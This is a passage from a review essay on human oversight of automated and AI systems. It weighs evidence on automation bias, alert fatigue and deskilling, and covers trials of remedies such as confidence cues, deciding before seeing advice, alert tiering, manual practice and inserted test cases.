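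Skitka's crew experiment gives limited support to the awareness requirement. Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid, but they were no better at noticing events it had missed. They also learned about the bias immediately before a short session, so the result is weak evidence of how an official would behave two years after reading a warning.

### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

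Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the survey of 41 policies mentioned earlier. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, some require that officials have discretion to depart from the machine's output, and others require that officials' involvement be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that people largely cannot.

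Green then argues that such policies can do harm even if overseers try their best. A government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Requiring human oversight therefore makes it easier to adopt a system that should have been rejected.

Green proposes requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the system. This moves the burden from the person reviewing individual cases to the institution that chose the system.

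The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County made good use of information that a faulty risk score had missed, while most of the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions than the algorithm. Given these mixed results, it is sensible to require evidence for each form of oversight. Green's claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems needs a different kind of evidence, about what the agencies would have done without those rules. They might have adopted the same systems with no human review.

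### Malpractice risk for doctors who disagree with AI

Courts can also affect how people use automation. A radiologist may have full authority to reject an AI system's finding but still fear being sued for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues reported in the journal *NEJM AI*.

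Mock jurors considered two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem than if it had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. These percentages do not measure how much the AI's disagreement with the radiologist swayed jurors, because the radiologist had made a serious mistake in every version and many jurors would have sided with the patient anyway.

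Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because a doctor has good reason to doubt any single alarm from a system that produces many false ones.

The risk of a lawsuit could lead even a doctor who distrusts the AI to accept its flags too often. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 10 of them correctly. A radiologist rightly dismisses 88 of the 90 false flags and wrongly dismisses one true one. The 88 correct dismissals spare patients unnecessary tests, but the wrong one is the decision most likely to end in court. Ordering a follow-up for every flag would protect the radiologist but put those patients through the tests. Bernstein worries about this "defensive medicine", but the experiment tested jurors and did not measure whether doctors change their behaviour.

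The American Medical Association has called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law could be fairer to doctors, who often have no say in which system their hospital buys. But if it protected those who follow a wrong recommendation and not those who wrongly reject a correct one, it would give doctors another reason to accept the AI's recommendations. Bettelheim also reports that doctors could reduce their malpractice risk by double-checking AI results. This would reward them for doing what their formal role requires, if they have time to do it.

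### The argument by premise

The claim that the three tendencies shape behaviour more than formal roles do depends on three premises:

- Trained operators who are formally responsible for a system still show the tendencies.
- Changing an operator's role, with everything else held fixed, changes behaviour little.
- Changing the conditions, with the role held fixed, changes behaviour greatly.

There is good evidence that trained operators show automation bias. Pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, and physicians who had studied AI did worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors. The evidence for deskilling and alert fatigue is weaker, because few studies follow the same professionals for long enough or establish which alerts deserved a response. Some professionals also did not behave as predicted. Air traffic controllers, for example, responded no worse to true alerts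 at facilities with more false ones. Training and responsibility therefore do not prevent these tendencies, but they may still have some effect. Testing this would require a comparison with people who lack training or responsibility.

The premise about changing the role is the weakest of the three. Requiring students to check, adding a second crew member, and holding pilots accountable produced no significant improvement. But accountability for accuracy reduced errors, and expecting individual feedback removed social loafing. The changes that worked generally gave people reason to expect that someone would examine their individual performance. The experiment with pilots is an exception, perhaps because they already expected such scrutiny.

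Workplace records also suggest that formal rules can affect how operators respond, as with the "mandatory" labels in Allegheny County and the mandatory alerts in one hospital's prescribing system. But the cases that received these labels and alerts also differed from the rest in other ways, so the operators' responses cannot be attributed entirely to the rules.

The evidence that conditions change behaviour is stronger. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, varying the pattern of an automated system's reliability substantially affected how many of its failures people caught. Nurses with one patient responded to alarms about three times as fast as nurses with several. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push reviewers towards routine acceptance. However, a ten-second countdown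 did not make pathologists abandon correct assessments more often, although it made the resulting errors larger. Many of the workplace comparisons also lacked random assignment, and people may have had good reasons to respond differently.

### Roles that set the conditions

An organisation often sets the conditions when it defines the role, although the argument treats the two as separate. The Army's formal rule making automatic engagement the default also affected how much time Patriot operators had to think and how often they practised identifying targets themselves. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice implies the same for process plants.

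Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must explicitly assign people to oversee a system and train them to do it, and that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Time and clear responsibilities also affect whether oversight works. Without these conditions, a person may be responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

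An experiment that holds working conditions fixed can underestimate the effect of a role. Suppose that pharmacists at a hospital approve drug orders while also answering the phone, and let through 50% of errors. The hospital gives them the title "safety reviewer" and a duty to check every order, and they let through 48%. It then adds protected time to the role, and they let through 30%. An experiment that kept their time constant would find a reduction of only 2 percentage points, although the complete role, including the protected time, reduced the rate by 20.

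A defender of the claim can argue that protected time produced most of the improvement and would have done so without a new title. That is a fair point about which part of the change affects people directly, but it is less helpful to a hospital manager, because creating a role that includes protected time may be the easiest way to ensure that people get it.

The objection holds only if the organisation provides the conditions that are supposed to come with the role. Uber's test drivers were required to watch the road, but supervisors rarely checked that they did. In such a workplace, the written role and the working conditions can conflict, so it makes sense to ask whether people follow the role or respond to the conditions.

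### What "more than" would mean

To say that conditions matter *more than* roles, researchers need to measure both effects in the same way. The number of errors that people let through is a reasonable choice, because it applies to any system with known errors. Skitka's experiments allow a rough comparison, since they used similar tasks and gave each crew six chances to make each kind of error:

| Change | Error | Before | After |
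|---|---|---|---|
| An imperfect aid is added | Missing an event the aid did not announce | 3% | 41% |
| "Could check" becomes "must check" | Following a wrong instruction | 64% | 55%, not significant |
| "Must check" and an explanation of the bias replace "could check" | Following a wrong instruction | 64% | 43% |

Adding the aid had by far the largest effect, which seems to support the claim, but adding an aid is a much bigger change than rewording an instruction, and it affects a different kind of error. A bigger change to the operator's role, such as a strict new system of accountability, might have more effect than making the aid slightly less reliable.

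The aid also changes the person's job. Students without it had to detect every event themselves, while students with it supervised a machine that detected most of them. Researchers could therefore count the 38-point increase in missed events as an effect of either conditions or the role. The accountability experiments are also ambiguous, because they show that roles can matter if a duty to explain one's decisions is part of the formal role, but that conditions matter if the duty is an incentive. The definition of a formal role as what the rules require favours treating the duty as part of the role, at least when it is written down.

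A better test would randomly assign both the role and the conditions, using differences that operators commonly meet at work. The combat identification experiment came closest, because it varied both the aid's reliability and the students' accountability. Its results suggest that the effect of reliability depended on whether the students were accountable. If this holds elsewhere, researchers cannot say in general whether roles or conditions matter more, because the effect of each depends on the other.

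## Trials of countermeasures

Testing a countermeasure also tests what causes the problem it is meant to fix. If people in the same role catch more errors after a designer changes the display, the display affected their behaviour. A failed trial provides weaker evidence, because the change may have been too small to matter. Even a successful remedy may work for a reason its designers did not intend.

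### A traffic light for chatbot advice

After their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

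Physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registry record, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red when this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green at 100%.

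The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

The physicians' role and ChatGPT's advice were the same in both groups, so the cues caused the difference between them, but it is unclear how. A red light may have led physicians to examine the recommendation more closely, as the researchers intended. They may also have used the light as a second opinion and deferred to three models instead of one. A third group with only a general warning about ChatGPT's accuracy would help separate these explanations.

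Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a natural one. Suppose that ChatGPT makes 100 mistakes in ordinary use and the other three models also make 40 of them. Those 40 recommendations could get a reassuring light, and a physician who trusted it would be worse protected than one who had no light.

The cues take only a moment to read, so they should add little time beyond any extra checking they prompt. Each physician took part in a single session, so the trial could not test whether the effect lasts. If the light often turned red when the advice was sound, physicians might learn to ignore it, as they do other alerts.

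### Deciding before seeing the advice

A popular remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. The best-known support comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

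Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which required them to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
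| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People using the three designs caught more of the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people using the designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first.

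*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They revised only 5% of the provisional diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed.

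On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers from the start. When the AI was right, they scored 94% compared with 96%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that deciding first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time:

4 × error rate > 2 × (1 − error rate).

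The AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings, so the radiologists would have gained more by agreeing with it more often. But with so few participants, the differences of 2 and 4 points could be due to chance.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version that shows advice only when it is needed. In one of their three experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition they saw the AI's judgement alongside the photographs. In another they decided first and saw the AI's judgement only if it contradicted theirs. The results work out as follows:

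| Per 1,000 pairs of photographs | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that people ended up sharing | 21 | 28 |
| Correct AI judgements that people rejected | 56 | 40 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Of the 28 errors that people shared with the AI, they accepted only nine after seeing its advice. They had made the other 19 on their own, and because their answers matched the AI's, the system showed them nothing and they had no reason to look again. This design could reduce people's own mistakes, but it is a poor way to catch the AI's mistakes.

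*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which people decided first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the AI's answer from the start, perhaps because an explanation aimed at their own choice was more persuasive. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first did worse once the AI was always wrong.

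The extra time depends on the design. The 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to every 1,000 decisions, whereas the veterinary radiologists averaged just over three minutes per X-ray in either order. Users may also resist these designs. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the three designs more complex, and they tended to follow wrong advice less often with the systems they liked less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand it. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they start entering careless first answers just to see the AI's.

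### Warnings and less direct advice

A warning may work better if people don't have to write a reply to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer their choices. People went along with 71.7% of the steered choices when they had no warning, and 53.7% when a second AI system warned them as the manipulation occurred. People who also had to write a reply to the warning did not differ detectably from those who had no warning.

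Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of writing a reply. It also tested deliberate manipulation, whereas most wrong recommendations at work are unintentional. People who learned about manipulative tactics beforehand flagged more of them but did not resist them significantly more often, so training people to recognise a bad influence may not be enough to help them resist it.

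Designers can also change how a system gives advice. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which a biased AI advised people on how to respond to emergency calls. Explicit instructions, such as to call the police, strongly influenced their decisions, but when the system only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

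This fits the earlier finding that when automation fails, it does more harm if it was recommending an action than if it was helping people analyse information. A flag takes no longer to read than an instruction, but it may also do less to correct people who are biased or mistaken themselves. An experiment with a biased AI cannot measure that loss.

### Training with automation failures

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* reports a view that clinicians will need to identify and counter their own biases when they use AI in clinical decisions. There is little evidence that teaching people to do this works. In Skitka's experiment with crews, this kind of teaching reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

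Letting people experience an automated system's failures may work better than telling them that failures occur. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the plant's readings. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong.

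Participants who had experienced failures went on to check significantly more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all the readings they needed to. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked the least, so more checking should prevent some commission errors. However, 24 people are too few to show how many.

The two groups had the same role and the same aid, so the result is good evidence that experience with a system affects how people supervise it. The training takes little time compared with the extra checking that follows. How long the benefit lasts is less clear. An operator who sees the system work perfectly for a year after the training has good reason to go back to checking less, and an experiment this short cannot show whether refresher sessions would prevent that.

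### Removing and ranking alerts

Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by removing the least useful alerts, hoping that clinicians will respond more to the rest. Ancker and colleagues describe two mechanisms for alert fatigue, one of which is desensitisation. If desensitisation is the cause, removing duplicates should help more than removing the same number of different alerts.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes a project, led by nursing informatics staff, that reduced interruptions by systematically finding alerts to retire or redesign. Fewer interruptions are welcome, but they do not show that nurses respond better to the remaining alerts. The review recommends tracking response times, reasons for overrides and later harm, as well as the number of alerts.

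Suppose a hospital issues 1,000 alerts, 50 of them true, and clinicians act on 20 of the true ones. The hospital then removes 500 alerts, including five true ones:

| | Before | After, response unchanged | After, response improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| True alerts | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of true alerts acted on | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| True alerts acted on | 20 | 18 | 27 |

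Clinicians must act on at least 44% of the remaining true alerts for patients to be as safe as before. A hospital that counts only alerts would report the same 50% reduction in both cases. The hospital also has to keep checking for the five problems it no longer warns about. Masud and colleagues' estimate that a hospital could suppress more than half of its drug allergy alerts is promising for this reason. However, the estimate comes from past records and does not show how prescribers would respond to the remaining alerts.

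Ranking alerts by importance has more direct support. *Tiering drug–drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic medical centres that based their alerts on the same set of drug interactions. The first centre displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the second displayed them all in the same way. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first centre and 34% at the second. For moderately severe alerts, the rates were 29% and 10%.

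The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the system did not let clinicians override the most severe alerts. The moderate alerts are a fairer test, since clinicians at both centres could dismiss them. But the centres may have differed in other ways, and the study measured acceptance rather than harm to patients.

Blocking an order outright can also cause harm. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2010), Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive either an almost unavoidable block or the usual practice when they prescribed warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, while those in the control group dropped about 14% of comparable orders. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

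This trial is relevant to the claim that formal roles matter little. The block changed the clinicians' role by removing most of their power to override, and their behaviour changed greatly. The software enforced the block, which makes it very different from an instruction to "check carefully".

Some designers keep the alert but make it less disruptive. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* calls pop-ups the least preferred way to increase acceptance. A message in the margin saves the clinician a click but is easier to miss, so it suits minor problems better than serious ones. Experts have to spend time removing or ranking alerts at the start and again whenever drugs or guidelines change, but this then saves time for everyone who would have dismissed those alerts. It is hard to know whether improvements in clinicians' responses last, because hospitals keep adding new alerts.

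### Practice without the automation

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Halfway through, some participants took over the engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes and then handed it back. They then detected significantly more of the automation's failures than participants who never took over.

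The ten minutes of manual work probably improved attention more than skill, since people don't forget how to read a gauge in under an hour. The benefit outlasted the manual period, but the experiment ended the same day, so it did not show whether the benefit would last longer. The drawback was that operators spent ten minutes doing a task by hand that the machine usually did well.

Aviation regulators recommend regular practice to preserve manual flying skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal operations when conditions are suitable, such as when the workload is low. Its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path also supports regular manual flying. US rules separately require simulator training in flying by hand in several situations, including stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed, which the crew of Air France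 447 failed to handle.

The advice to practise flying by hand is sensible but largely untested as a remedy. The main evidence is that pilots who have flown by hand recently tend to do it better, but those pilots may differ in other ways. A proper trial would assign pilots to different amounts of manual flying and test them a year later. It could also show how much practice is enough. Steering by hand may not preserve the cognitive skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest, so pilots would also have to practise navigating without the flight management computer.

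Scheduled practice has also been proposed for medicine, where it would mean worse care for some patients. In the study of US veterans' hospitals, AI devices raised the adenoma detection rate by four or five percentage points. If endoscopists switched the device off for one examination in ten, they would miss adenomas in about four or five more patients per 1,000 examined. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid these misses, but it might not preserve the skill of moving the camera.

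The evidence is better for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues' experiment with a tutoring chatbot shows that a tool's design can limit never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place), at least in school mathematics. The result does not establish that the same safeguards would help an expert keep a skill.

### Inserted test cases

Airport screeners look at thousands of harmless bags for every one that contains a weapon. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether they caught it.

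People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep detecting targets when these became rare again.

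The gain came mainly from a greater willingness to answer "yes" rather than from better perception. Inserted cases are therefore likely to increase false alarms too, so airport screeners would open more harmless bags. It is also hard to confirm that inserted cases help screeners find real weapons, because such weapons are rare and nobody counts the ones that get through.

An organisation could apply the method to people who approve an AI system's recommendations. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations a week and two are wrong. Adding 20 deliberate errors a week would take the reviewer an extra hour, at three minutes each. Errors would become about ten times as common, and the reviewer would get regular feedback. After five weeks, the employer could use the 100 test cases to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

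Anthropic used planted commands in this way to measure how well people review an AI agent's requests, but not to improve their reviewing. No one has tested whether regular test cases would make such reviewers more careful. Reviewers might learn to recognise the artificial errors, and a hospital would need a reliable way to stop a fake drug order from reaching a patient. If test cases do help, it may be partly because reviewers know someone will see their individual results. Knowing this also removed social loafing in earlier experiments.

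### A redesigned interface for oversight work

Most remedies aim to make people more accurate, but another approach is to make oversight a better job, on the theory that bored or discouraged people will not keep doing it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, developed ideas for this in four workshops where people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

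In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then tried some of the ideas in a real workplace. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, who had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything.

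In the ninth week, the researchers added six features. Tutors could filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, send messages to students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that its explanations were shorter and its hints gave away less of the answer.

Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and discussing them with colleagues. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the other's rating did not change. However, only one rated the work as more sociable than before, and tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered. The trial had no comparison group, and tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term.

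The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it cannot show that more satisfying oversight is more effective, although that is plausible over longer periods. Letting tutors choose interesting conversations could make oversight worse if the dull ones contain serious errors. The researchers also did not set out to measure how the features affected throughput.

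The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements and help people discuss them, but that the teaching team or the organisation using the AI has to set the standard for judging which corrections are right.
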